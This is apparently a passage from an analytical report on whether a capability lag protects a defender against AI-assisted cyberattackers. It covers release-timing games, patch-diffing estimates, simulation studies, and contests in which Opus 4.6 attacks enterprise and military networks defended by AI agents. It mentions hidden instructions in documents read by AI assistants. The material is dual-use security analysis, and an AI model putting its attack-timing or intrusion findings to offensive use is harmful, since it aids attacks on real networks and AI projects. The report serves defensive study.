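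In the main case, which has two flaws, the best W is 24 weekly rounds, or about five and a half months. Compared with immediate public release, it improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 and reduces attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Holding the attacker back for the entire game would improve welfare by 3.75, so the first 24 weeks provide almost all of the benefit.

At 24 weeks, another week of delay would hurt the AI company more than it would help the defender, assuming the company loses 0.05 per week. This does not mean the defender is safe at that lag. If the company lost less per week, a longer window would be justified. The best window also depends on the number of flaws, and is 12 weeks for one flaw and 24 for two. Both windows are slightly longer than a defender with Mythos Preview needs to ship the fixes, which is about 10 weeks for one and 20 for two when it works on one step at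 a time. A defender that could repair many flaws in parallel might not need a longer window for each additional one.

For the game with one flaw, Landolt and colleagues also varied the panel's estimates at random, 150 times for each step up the ladder. The months in the table below come from the models' release dates, and the rest comes from those simulations.

| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Months between them | Draws in which some lag was best | Median best window | Attacks averted |
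|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o4-mini | 11.1 | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| o4-mini | Opus 4.5 | 7.3 | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 2.0 | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

A longer lag generally averts more attacks, except in the last two rows. A two-month lag behind Mythos Preview averts more attacks than a slightly longer lag behind Opus 4.6, because Mythos Preview was a much bigger improvement. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on LessWrong, makes a similar point about general ability. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, it estimates that the jump to Mythos Preview would have taken over eight months at the earlier pace, rather than two.

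The 80% to 95% figures probably overstate how robust the result is. The simulations measured uncertainty by the disagreement among the five personas, which all ran on the same model, and Lorenz and Fritz found that a panel's final spread understates uncertainty. In one of their comparisons, personas on the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points after discussion, while the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4.

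### From a capability gap to weeks and months

The release game compares neighboring generations, but its rates can also give a rough idea of how far behind an attacker would have to be to arrive too late. The calculation below is this report's own. It uses mean waiting times for a single flaw and assumes that both sides start on the same day and keep the same model throughout.

A defender with Mythos Preview needs 3.2 weeks to find the flaw, 3.2 to write a fix, 2.7 to test it and 1 to ship it. The fix ships after about 10.2 weeks and reaches full coverage after 19.2. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit. With Opus 4.6, for example, these steps take 4.5 and 7.1 weeks, which add up to 11.7 because of rounding.

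The models' release dates convert each gap into months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated April 7, 2026. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists release dates of February 5, 2026 for that model and November 24, 2025 for Opus 4.5. OpenAI (2025) announced o4-mini on April 16, 2025, and GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

| Attacker's model | Lag | Attacker ready, on average | Chance of being ready before full coverage, nine-week installation | Same, one-week installation |
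|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | none | 7.1 weeks | 97% | 75% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.0 months | 11.7 weeks | 82% | 51% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.4 months | 14.2 weeks | 73% | 41% |
| o4-mini | 11.7 months | 22.6 weeks | 48% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 months | 39.3 weeks | 24% | 10% |

On average, an attacker with Opus 4.5 is ready five weeks before the fix is installed everywhere, and an attacker with o4-mini is ready about three weeks after. The lag required for defenders to finish first, on average, is therefore between 4.4 and 11.7 months. Linear interpolation gives about nine months.

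If installation took one week instead of nine, the fix would be everywhere after 11.2 weeks. With the models on both sides unchanged, the attacker with Opus 4.6 would then be slightly late on average, and the required lag would fall to just under two months. Installing the fix eight weeks faster helps the defender about as much as seven more months of lead.

In the earlier models, the rule under nested discovery was that the lag has to equal the remediation time, so a defender who needs about 16 weeks from finding a flaw to full coverage would be safe with a lead of just under four months. In this game, the defender needs a longer lead because each week of lag delays the attacker by much less than a week. The attacker doesn't have to wait for a better model, since its old one will eventually produce the exploit. Being two months behind, or almost nine weeks, delays the exploit by only 4.6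 weeks, and being almost a year behind delays it by about 15 weeks.

Luck also matters a lot, which the averages don't show. The last two columns of the table, which come from the full distribution of waiting times, fall gradually. An attacker almost a year behind still has about an even chance of being ready before a nine-week installation is complete. With one-week installation, an attacker almost two years behind still has a 10% chance for each flaw. To keep the chance below 5%, a project would need a longer lead than any in the table.

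### Starting from the fix

Those chances leave out patch diffing, in which an attacker builds an exploit from a published fix. This helps far-behind attackers most because they don't have to find the flaw themselves. An attacker with o4-mini needs 22.6 weeks to find and exploit a flaw unaided, but only 10 weeks, on average, to build an exploit from a fix. With Opus 4.5, building an exploit from a fix takes an average of 6.7 weeks. By then, about a quarter of machines would still lack the fix if installation takes nine weeks.

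Suppose an attacker without an exploit switches to patch diffing as soon as the fix ships. If installation takes nine weeks, the chance of having an exploit ready before every system is patched rises from 82% to 89% for Opus 4.6, from 48% to 67% for o4-mini, and from 24% to 45% for GPT-4o. If installation takes one week, switching makes no difference, because every system is patched before the attacker can use what it learns from the fix.

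Landolt and colleagues also find that the results depend on installation speed. When installation is slow, patch diffing accounts for up to 21% of the attacker's exploits with one flaw and up to 54% with two. It disappears if installation takes less than about two weeks. The success rate for reverse-engineering hardly affects their results, because an attacker close to the frontier can build an exploit about as quickly from its own discovery as from a patch. This applies less to an attacker a year or more behind, which discovers flaws slowly.

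The panel's rates for this step also look low. According to the paper's introduction, the time from fix to exploit has fallen to hours, but the panel's rate of 0.29 a week for Mythos Preview implies an average of more than three weeks. The security company Rapid7 reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance in the US government's catalog of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. That median covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it understates how long exploitation typically takes. But if diffing reliably took a week, an attacker with any of these models could have an exploit when only about a ninth of machines had the fix. A lead in finding flaws would then protect the defender only until the fix shipped.

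### How the assumptions affect the lag required

The most important assumption may be that each step gets one attempt a week. AI agents can try many times a day, and a state can run many agents at once. If every AI step took a seventh as long, so the table's weeks became days, but installation still took 63 days, the defender would ship a fix after about 10 days and reach full coverage after 73. The attacker with GPT-4o would be ready after 39 days, so even a lag of almost two years would not protect the defender. If installation took a week, the defender would need a lag of about seven months. The required lag would return to just under two months only if installation took a single day.

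So the important comparison is between installation time and the time AI needs for the other steps. If the panel's rates are too slow, the nine-month estimate is too low. Lorenz and Fritz found GPT-5.1 more conservative than another leading model when it had to extrapolate a long way, which weakly suggests that the rates are too slow.

The 63-day figure counts from when someone first detects a flaw, according to Edgescan's *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026), whereas the game counts from when the fix ships. The game may therefore count twice some of the time spent writing and testing a fix, which would make the required lag too long. The newer report also puts the software industry's average at 53 days, which would reduce the estimate to between seven and eight months.

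On the other hand, the game treats the average time to install a fix as the time by which every machine has it. If machines receive a fix at a steady pace and the average machine waits 63 days, the last one waits 126. The last machine would then get the fix after about 28 weeks, and the lag required would be about 15 months instead of nine. Real installation isn't steady, though. According to the security company Qualys, organizations had closed 37% of critical flaws after seven days in 2025, well ahead of the 11% that the game assumes for the first week. But other flaws can stay open much longer. Edgescan found that large companies leave 37% of the flaws discovered in a year unfixed.

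A hardened project could presumably do much better than these companies, since it controls its own machines and some organizations already close flaws within a day. One-week installation is probably closer to the right target. But the game understates the risk to such a project because it assumes that damage falls in proportion to coverage. That makes sense for criminals attacking the general public, but not for an attacker who needs only one way into one project. The lag required is therefore longer than the game's welfare figures suggest.

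The game also treats a weaker model as a slower version of a stronger one, so every model eventually finds every flaw and builds every exploit. In reality, some flaws may be beyond an older model however many times it tries, in which case a shorter lag would be enough to protect the defender. There is some evidence that the panel understated the differences between models. Mozilla fixed about ten times as many Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, while the panel's discovery rate rose by a factor of only 1.4. However, the game also leaves out flaws that the defender's model could never find, and a longer lead would not help with those.

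Three is also a very small number of flaws. When installation takes one week, an attacker almost two years behind has a 10% chance of being in time for each flaw. If there were ten such flaws, all independent, and both sides could work on them all at once, the attacker would have a 66% chance of being in time for at least one. The game also adds no new flaws after the start, so a defender can finish its work and be safe for good. Both simplifications make the game understate the required lag.

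The defender's perfect view of the attacker has the same effect. A defender who knows which flaw the attacker is closest to exploiting can fix that one first, and can time the release of a fix to limit patch diffing. Landolt and colleagues argue that their conclusion still holds because the protection comes from the capability gap, not from the defender's information. That is a reasonable defense of their claim that a gap helps, but it gives less support to conclusions about how large the gap has to be.

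The attacker in the game cares only about causing damage and can attack at no expense or risk to itself. Most real attackers have limited budgets and fear retaliation, so they would attack less often, and a smaller lag might be enough to deter them. The difference is probably smaller for a state that fears losing the AI race.

Stealth could change the answer in either direction. In the game, an attack reveals nothing useful to the defender, so the attacker can reuse an exploit every week until the fix reaches everyone. In reality, the first use may lead the defender to the flaw, which would shorten the lag required. But a careful intruder may enter once, create another way in and remain after the fix arrives. The game leaves this out because it ends the damage from a flaw once everyone has the fix.

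It also assumes that the attacker starts with nothing. A state that already knew of a flaw would skip the discovery step, which would cut the o4-mini attacker's average time from 22.6 weeks to 14.3. That is well before the fix would be fully installed if installation took nine weeks. A state that already had a working exploit could use it during the roughly ten weeks before the fix shipped, however far behind its AI was. A state already inside the network might not need the flaw at all. But the leader can also have a head start, because it may use its best model privately for months before anyone else knows about it.

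Finally, the game lets one AI company decide what the attacker can use. Companies do restrict access to some extent. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes a model that only vetted organizations can use, while the public gets a version with safeguards that block or limit risky work. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites an observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If a competitor releases a comparable model after two months, a planned lag of 24 weeks lasts only about nine weeks. A trailing state can also keep improving its own models during the contest. The nine-month estimate assumes that the state uses the same model throughout, so it is too low for a rival that is catching up.

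## Growth models and simulations of a continuing race

The release game in *The Oracle's Gambit* covers a single new model, but a real race would continue. Both sides would get better models every few months, developers would keep adding code with new flaws, and a trailing state could run many more copies of the models it has. An attacker that starts far behind could succeed if its activity grows faster than the leader's ability to find and fix flaws, so growth rates matter as well as the size of the lag.

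### When attackers multiply faster than repairs

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* models a defender facing a steady stream of new flaws. The defender discovers each one after a delay and adds it to a repair queue. Attackers discover flaws independently, and each active attacker attracts more. An attacker leaves after exploiting the flaw once. The attackers could be people or AI agents. The paper cites a 2026 campaign in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut software and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

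Let f be the rate at which the defender discovers a flaw, and let c be its spare patching capacity, the rate at which it can patch flaws minus the rate at which new ones appear. If it can patch one flaw per unit of time and 0.8 new ones appear, c is 0.2. Each flaw then spends an average of five units of time in the queue, though patching it takes only one.

Let k be the growth rate of the group targeting a flaw, which is the rate at which each attacker attracts another minus the rate at which each one leaves. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if k is lower than both f and c. The group grows exponentially for as long as the flaw stays open, while the chance that the flaw is still open falls exponentially. Averaged over all flaws, the group multiplies by

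M = f × c / ((f − k) × (c − k))

which goes to infinity as k approaches either f or c. Most flaws would still suffer a limited number of exploits. The average becomes infinite because a few flaws stay open for a very long time and attract enormous numbers of attackers.

If new attackers also arrive on their own at rate i, and each active attacker exploits the flaw at rate u, the expected number of exploits is

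(u × i / k) × ((M − 1) / k − 1/f − 1/c)

In the paper's main example, f is 0.25, c is 0.2, k is 0.15, u is 0.25 and i is 0.4. M is then 10, and attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. Patching is the bottleneck. If new flaws appeared slightly faster, at a rate of 0.85 instead of 0.8, c would fall to 0.15 and the average would be infinite.

If AI doubles the rates on both sides, the defender loses control. Its discovery rate doubles to 0.5 and its spare patching capacity rises to 1.2, so discovery is now the bottleneck. But k rises from 0.15 to 0.55, because attackers attract each other twice as fast and leave at the same rate as before. Against this improved defender, attackers would need only 1.875 times their original rates.

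This result depends heavily on how the defender divides its effort between discovery and patching. The paper proves that for a fixed total of the two rates, the best split makes f equal to c. In the doubled case, both would be 0.85 and the expected number of exploits per flaw would be 3.8, far below the original 34. So equal progress on both sides is mainly dangerous to a defender that lets discovery or patching fall behind. The calculation assumes that extra discovery takes as much effort as extra patching, which may not be true if AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them.

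### How a trailing attacker can overturn a lead

The same formula can describe an attacker that is behind but growing faster. In the invented example below, AI initially multiplies the leader's original discovery and patching rates by 4, and this multiplier grows by 50% a year. The attacker's multiplier, which applies to the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others, starts at 1 and doubles every year. Each row assumes that the system has time to settle at that year's rates.

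| Year | Leader's multiplier | Attacker's multiplier | Discovery rate (f) | Attackers' growth rate (k) | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.35 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 8 | 3.38 | 2.95 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 20.25 | 16 | 5.06 | 6.15 | infinite |

The attacker is still behind in year 4, but its activity now grows faster than the leader can discover flaws. There is little warning of this, because exploits per flaw barely rise in the first year and the leader's absolute advantage in the multiplier keeps growing until year 3.

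With these rates, the attacker's multiplier has to stay below about 62.5% of the leader's once both are large. If both multipliers double every year and the attacker follows the leader's path some months behind, the lag has to be at least eight months. If they double every six months, a four-month lag is enough. But a leader that kept f equal to c would not need a lead, because it could withstand an attacker with a multiplier over 50% higher than its own.

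Attacks continue below the threshold, which only separates a steady flow of attacks from runaway growth. Even in year 0, there is about one exploit for every six flaws, and a single exploit might be enough against a hardened project.

The model also fits a crowd of criminals better than a state, whose agents can multiply only as fast as the state can supply computing power. In a variant where interest in a flaw fades, the number of attackers can't grow forever and the expected number of exploits stays finite. The sudden change at the threshold is therefore less certain than the general point that a defender's slowest step limits how much its lead helps.

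### When searching stops being worthwhile

An attacker might also give up because searching costs more than it is likely to gain. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, analyze a game in which the defender first commits to a discovery rate and a repair rate. The attacker observes both and decides how much effort to spend searching. If the defender finds the flaw first, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker finds it first, it benefits until the defender completes a repair. The attacker does best by not searching at all once

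discovery rate × repair rate ≥ v × r / w

where v is the value to the attacker of each unit of time that the exploit works, r is the rate at which a unit of search effort finds flaws, and w is the cost of that effort. To see why, consider an attacker that spends very little. Each unit of effort gives it a chance of about r divided by the discovery rate of winning the race, and winning is worth v divided by the repair rate. If the product of the two is less than w, even the first unit of effort loses money.

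A capability lag would reduce r. In the paper's illustration, v is 4 and every other quantity is 1, which gives the attacker a 50% chance of breaking in. Halving r reduces that chance to 29%, and the attacker gives up when r falls to a quarter. If the same search effort became twice as productive every year, a fall to a quarter would correspond to a two-year lag.

This condition gives a definite cutoff, unlike independent discovery in the earlier models, but the cutoff depends on the attacker's motives as much as on its skill. If the attack were worth ten times as much, r would have to fall to one fortieth before the attacker gave up, which would take a lag of more than five years. A state that believes its survival is at stake might keep searching at almost any lag. Low prices could also make up for weak models, because the condition depends on r divided by w, the amount of searching that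 a given budget buys.

Majumdar and Chavan write about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads. The race they model does not depend on the type of flaw, so it should apply to ordinary software too. It fits sabotage and spying fairly well, because an intruder benefits from staying inside longer. It fits the theft of model weights less well, because repairs cannot undo the copying. If the stolen weights are worth V, the condition becomes discovery rate ≥ V × r / w, and faster repair no longer helps to deter the attacker.

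The paper also considers whether deterring the attacker is worth the cost to the defender. If each unit of time under compromise costs the defender 8, a unit of discovery rate costs 1.5 and a unit of repair rate costs 2, the defender's cheapest option is to improve both rates a little and accept a one-in-three chance of compromise. Higher losses make full deterrence more attractive, so the leader would probably pay more to protect a major AI project than a company would to protect an ordinary product.

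Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender eventually fixes every flaw in a system of fixed size if each remaining flaw has a lasting chance of discovery, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. If the system keeps growing, the defender still eventually fixes each particular flaw, but another flaw may always be open. An AI project that constantly changes its software is closer to the growing case.

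Repairs that remove a whole family of flaws can greatly reduce the testing needed to fix them all. Suppose there are 100 flaws in ten equal families, and each round of testing picks one of the 100 at random. Fixing the flaws one by one takes an average of 519 rounds, while fixing a whole family at a time takes 29. A leader might therefore gain more from a model that can identify the common cause of many flaws than from one that finds individual flaws faster.

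### A ransomware game in which both sides learn

Li and Liao (2025), in *Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?*, simulate 100 rounds of ransomware attacks by one attacker on nine targets. Liao is at Central Michigan University and Li is at Albion College. Every player starts with the same AI level, 0.5, and improves as the game goes on. In each round, the attacker chooses the targets that it expects to be profitable and demands a ransom if it gets in. Its chance of success against a target is

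1 − e^(−attacker's AI level / target's AI level)

This formula gives an attacker a 63% chance of success when its level equals the target's. The chance falls to 39% at half the target's level and 10% at a tenth. To keep it below 5%, the target needs almost 20 times the attacker's level. If attempts were independent, an attacker at a tenth of the target's level would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, the same as an equal attacker has in one. Li and Liao chose the formula for its general shape and did not fit it to data, so these figures follow from an assumption and are not empirical findings.

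In the run Li and Liao present, the attacker overtook four targets that had led early on and stayed ahead of two others throughout. Two targets gained a lasting advantage over it, and one came from behind to pass it. The attacker's total funds grew, though more slowly when targets had better AI. Li and Liao suggest the attacker probably did well because it learned from all nine targets, while each target learned only from attacks on itself.

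The rules also help whichever side is behind. Each side's basic learning rate in round t is 1 / (1 + t × own level / opponent's level). In round 10, a side with half its opponent's level has a learning rate of 17%, and its opponent has one below 5%. Because the rules build in some catching up, the simulation is weak evidence of whether real trailing states catch up. Li and Liao report that rising profits and the varied patterns of AI progress recurred in other runs, but all players began at the same level in every run, so the game does not test the effect of an initial lag.

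In a contest between two states, the attacker would also lack the main advantage it has in this game. The leader can learn from attacks on many organizations and share the results with its AI projects. But a trailing state can practice on less protected networks before it attacks a hardened one.

### Training attackers and defenders against each other

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by rewards. Several groups have used it to train attackers and defenders in simulated networks. The study that comes closest to testing relative capability is *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026). It uses CybORG, a simulator used in a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. In the study's scenario, an attacker starts on one machine in a network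 of 13 and tries to disrupt a critical server.

KEEP is a leading defender trained against two scripted attackers. Potteiger and colleagues stopped it from learning and trained new attackers against it. Some of these had extra abilities, such as flooding machines with traffic or using a stealthier intrusion that monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. Finally, they let KEEP train against the new attackers. The table shows the average share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the server, over 1,000 simulated attacks per setting.

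| Attacker's new abilities | Against the original defender | After the defender retrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Flooding | 43% | 0% |
| Stealthier intrusion | 71% | 8% |
| Both | 63% | 0% |

Whichever side had adapted last nearly always won. The defender started one update behind, and its retraining put the attacker one update behind. However, the defender had retrained against the same attacker it then faced, and the attacker had no chance to respond. The last column is therefore close to the best case for a leader, because a leader would rarely have a copy of its rival's system to train against.

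Better training helped the attacker even without new abilities. The defender that had won the competition completely stopped both scripted attackers. An attacker trained with the competition's reward system, using the same actions, disrupted the server in 3% of steps. An attacker trained with a reward system that gave credit for progress through each stage of an attack disrupted it in 66%. A lag in access to tools may therefore matter less than a lag in learning to use them.

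In a similar test in *The MAL Simulator* (2026), every defender scored significantly lower against a trained attacker it had not seen before, possibly because this attacker preferred a route on which defenders could observe fewer steps. Defenders that do well against familiar attackers may do much worse against a rival that has developed separately, even if that rival is less capable overall.

When both sides keep learning, neither seems to hold a large advantage for long. In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) evolved teams of attackers and defenders in a larger CybORG scenario. Each side had a population of ten candidate strategies, which evolved for at least 20 generations in each of six trials. When only one side evolved, its scores peaked higher and stayed high for longer than when both did. With both evolving,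 each side's best scores fluctuated. Hemberg and colleagues did not test the evolved teams against new opponents or give either side a head start.

A lag can also prevent an attacker from learning. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) added trainable defenders to Microsoft's CyberBattleSim simulator and trained both sides for 300,000 steps on a ten-machine network. In one setup, the defender kept shutting down too much of the network, which ended the exercise and sent the attacker back to the start. By the time the defender learned to avoid this, the attacker was too far behind to make progress, and it scored only 6 points even on an undefended network. When Kunz and colleagues removed the early ending, an attacker trained alongside a defender scored 310 points on an undefended network and 96 against its defender.

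A trailing state that fails early in every operation might similarly get little practice at the later stages. But unlike the simulated attacker, it can build copies of common systems and practice on them.

Kunz and colleagues also compared defenders with different training. An attacker trained alone scored 321 points with no defender, 127 against a defender that had trained against a random attacker, and 99 against one that had trained jointly with a learning attacker. This suggests that training against a stronger attacker helps the defender, although the uncertainty ranges for the last two scores overlap. Early results suggested that defenders could overspecialize and do poorly against an attacker trained with a different algorithm.

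A fuller test would pit attackers from many stages of training against defenders from many stages. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, explain that this takes a lot of computation because each pairing needs many simulation runs, and 50 strategies on each side make 2,500 pairings. Their method simulates the pairings that matter most and predicts the others. They use it to find equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy, but a similar grid of pairings could also show how an older attacker fares against a newer defender.

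### What the simulations leave out

The most important omission from these simulations is the search for unknown flaws. In CybORG and CyberBattleSim, agents choose from a menu of actions, such as scanning a machine or exploiting a service, and the simulator determines whether the action works. The agents don't have to find a flaw in real code or write a working exploit, though a better model's main advantage over a worse one may lie in those skills. The experiments therefore mostly compare how well each side moves through a network once usable flaws exist. Language-model agents that write their own commands on working networks face a more realistic task.

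Repairs are also unrealistically simple. A simulated defender can restore a machine in a single action, whereas a real one may need weeks to test and install a fix. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) adds that real adversaries don't take turns and may behave in ways the defender has never seen.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) points out that agents can also learn to exploit quirks of a simplified simulator and then behave unpredictably elsewhere. Kunz and colleagues mention an early CybORG test on only three machines in which about a third of attempts to move trained agents from the simulator to virtual machines failed. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security and judged that 39 used sufficiently realistic environments, 15 made some effort at realism and 12 used overly simple ones.

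None of these models or simulations gives a lag in months. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* and Majumdar and Chavan use abstract units of time, Li and Liao count rounds, and the reinforcement-learning studies count training steps or generations. The eight-month and two-year figures above depend on an assumed doubling time and illustrative starting rates. No similar conversion to months is available for the trained agents. The simulated attackers in Potteiger and colleagues' study overturned a strong defense after about 1.25 million training steps, but that count does not indicate how long a trailing state would need to do the same to a hardened project.

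## Contests between AI attackers and AI defenders

Because agents built on language models can operate computers, researchers can put an AI attacker and an AI defender on the same network and see which wins. Most tests of hacking ability still have no defender. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests leave out the help AI gives defenders, and argue that assessments now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

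Most of the network contests described here come from Alias Robotics, a Spanish maker of AI security tools, and its academic and commercial partners.

### Equal models and a 15-minute clock

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between two AI teams on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing hacking. Each team received a copy of the same vulnerable computer and had 15 minutes to protect it and break into the other team's. Both teams used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to attack and defend, so the capability lag was zero. Each defending agent had full administrator access to its team's machine, while each attacking agent had only the address of the opponent's.

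| Outcome | Teams (out of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 13 | 28% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 24% |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15% |

Defenders succeeded 54% of the time and attackers 28%, a difference unlikely to be luck (p = 0.019). But many defenders damaged their own services, often by changing settings that had nothing to do with the flaw. If a successful defense has to keep every service running, the defenders' rate falls to 24% and they no longer have an advantage.

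With only 46 teams, the data can't show the near-parity between attack and defense that Balassone and colleagues infer from them. The true gap between gaining access and a complete defense could be anything from 4 points in the defender's favor to 30 in the attacker's.

A defender can patch one flaw and still lose the machine through another, or patch after the attacker is already inside. In a count from the match results, attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines on which the defender had patched something and 5 of the 21 on which it had not. Patching made no visible difference to whether the attacker got in, possibly because the same flaws were easiest for both sides to find.

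The short time limit also held attackers back. Twelve matches were draws, and only one attacker gained full control of a machine. People sometimes had to step in when agents got stuck.

Later matches from the same company suggest that the software around a model also affects which side wins. In another paper titled *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used game theory to work out the most likely attack routes and gave a running summary to both of a team's agents. In one exercise this team won 52% of matches, against 29% for a team without the summary. In another it won 55%, against 15% for a team whose two agents got separate guidance. A trailing state might make up part of its lag with better software around its model, although the leader can improve its software too.

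### Where the defender sits

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) moved the contests from single machines to whole networks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that Alias Robotics makes for customers who need to keep their data on their own computers.

The first contests took place on two test networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30. The attacker had an hour to collect flags, which are hidden pieces of text that prove it reached a particular place.

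| Position of the defender | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| On one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| On every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| Central control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Using alias2-mini or Opus 4.6 as the defender made almost no difference to the results, which differed by a single flag across all the arrangements. alias2-mini was faster, finishing its initial hardening in 3 to 5 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took 4 to 15. A defender on one machine achieved little because the attacker went through an identical, unguarded machine. Central control stopped the attacker completely and cost $1 to $7 a session.

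So a much weaker model stopped a stronger attacker on these networks. But on the larger network, the defenders did it by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted this as a complete defense and did not score whether legitimate users could still work. In the 15-minute matches, requiring defenders to keep services running cut their success rate by more than half, and a similar rule might well have disqualified some of these defenses. An AI project could cut off a few machines this way, but not the ones its researchers and training runs depend on.

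### An enterprise network and a military one

The next contests used two larger and more realistic networks from Cyber Ranges, a company that runs exercises for military, government and business clients. One has about 20 machines and imitates a technology company's network. The other comes from a military intelligence exercise and imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines behind separate firewalls.

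The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. It also had a map of the network, administrator passwords for every machine and access to the monitoring software, while the attacker had to discover the internal network for itself. Each defended case was run once.

| Network | Defender | Length of session | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None (first session) | 5h04m | 6 of 13 |
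| Enterprise | None (second session) | 4h11m | 11 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4h45m | 11 of 13 |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12h09m | 6 of 13 |
| Military | None | about 48h over several sessions | 16, including some beyond the original 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4h39m | 0 of 15 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6h53m | 0 of 15 |

On the enterprise network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the Opus 4.6 defender increased the time to compromise from 4h11m to 12h09m and reduced the number of machines taken from 11 to 6. The alias2-mini defender had almost no effect. It noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but never changed the network's passwords and locked itself out after four hours. Opus 4.6 changed the users' passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring software, which undid much of that work.

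The stronger defender probably helped less than those figures suggest. Its run is compared with the attacker's better of two undefended sessions, and in the other the attacker also took only six machines, partly because some workstations crashed. The 12h09m is also the length of the whole session, and the attacker had stolen login credentials for the entire network after about four and a half hours. Against alias2-mini it reached the same point after 1h44m, so by this measure the stronger defender delayed the attacker by a little under three hours more.

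On the military network, the attack failed against both defenders, but for different reasons. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. alias2-mini never detected the attacker. It monitored the wrong part of the network and had put its firewall rules on its own machine. In its case, the attack failed because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts.

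Neither military run lasted long enough to show that the network was secure. With no defender, the attacker took only three machines in a first session of about four hours, and it conquered the network in a later session that lasted more than 22 hours. A state attacking an AI project could keep trying for months.

### Twenty more runs on the same networks

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) used both networks again, with more runs. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat," the security industry's term for skilled and usually state-backed hackers. Opus 4.6 was always the attacker, playing one of five real groups with links to Russia, China or North Korea. Each role faced each defender once on each network, for a total of 20 runs. A run lasted about six hours, including the defender's 30-minute head start.

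The attacker compromised the enterprise network in all ten runs. On the military network, all ten runs ended in a successful defense or a stalemate, whichever model was defending. The table shows how many enterprise machines the attacker took.

| Attacker's role | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|
| APT28 (Russia) | 6 | 12 |
| APT29 (Russia) | 3 | 6 |
| APT41 (China) | 4 | 11 |
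| APT44 (Russia) | 2 | 10 |
| Lazarus (North Korea) | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 4.6 | 9.8 |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout, not the defender's model, determined who won. The military network is split into isolated sections, while an intruder can move around the enterprise network fairly freely. But the two networks also differ in their passwords. The enterprise network's security tools came with factory passwords, and Balassone and colleagues describe changing them in advance as the decisive defensive step. Two networks are too few to separate the effects of layout and passwords.

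The defender's model also mattered more than a count of wins and losses shows. The attacker took more machines from alias2-mini in all five roles, and about twice as many on average. For an attacker trying to reach one particular system, such as the store that holds a model's weights, controlling ten machines rather than two could matter a lot. The win and loss labels are also inconsistent. An enterprise run in which the attacker took two machines counts as a compromise, while a military run with the same number counts as a defense. In that military run, the attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended.

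Fast detection made little difference. In the run with the fastest detection, at eight minutes, the defender still lost 12 machines. Preparing before the attacker arrived did help, which is encouraging for a leader in AI because it would have months to prepare a project instead of half an hour.

### Which attackers faced which defenders

The grid shows which attackers faced which defenders, and so how much of the question these contests cover. Each flag count comes from an undefended network, and "runs" are both studies' contests on the enterprise and military networks.

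| Attacker | No AI defender | alias2-mini defends | Opus 4.6 defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias2-mini | 0 of 164 flags on test networks, 1 of 27 in a practice lab | not tested | not tested |
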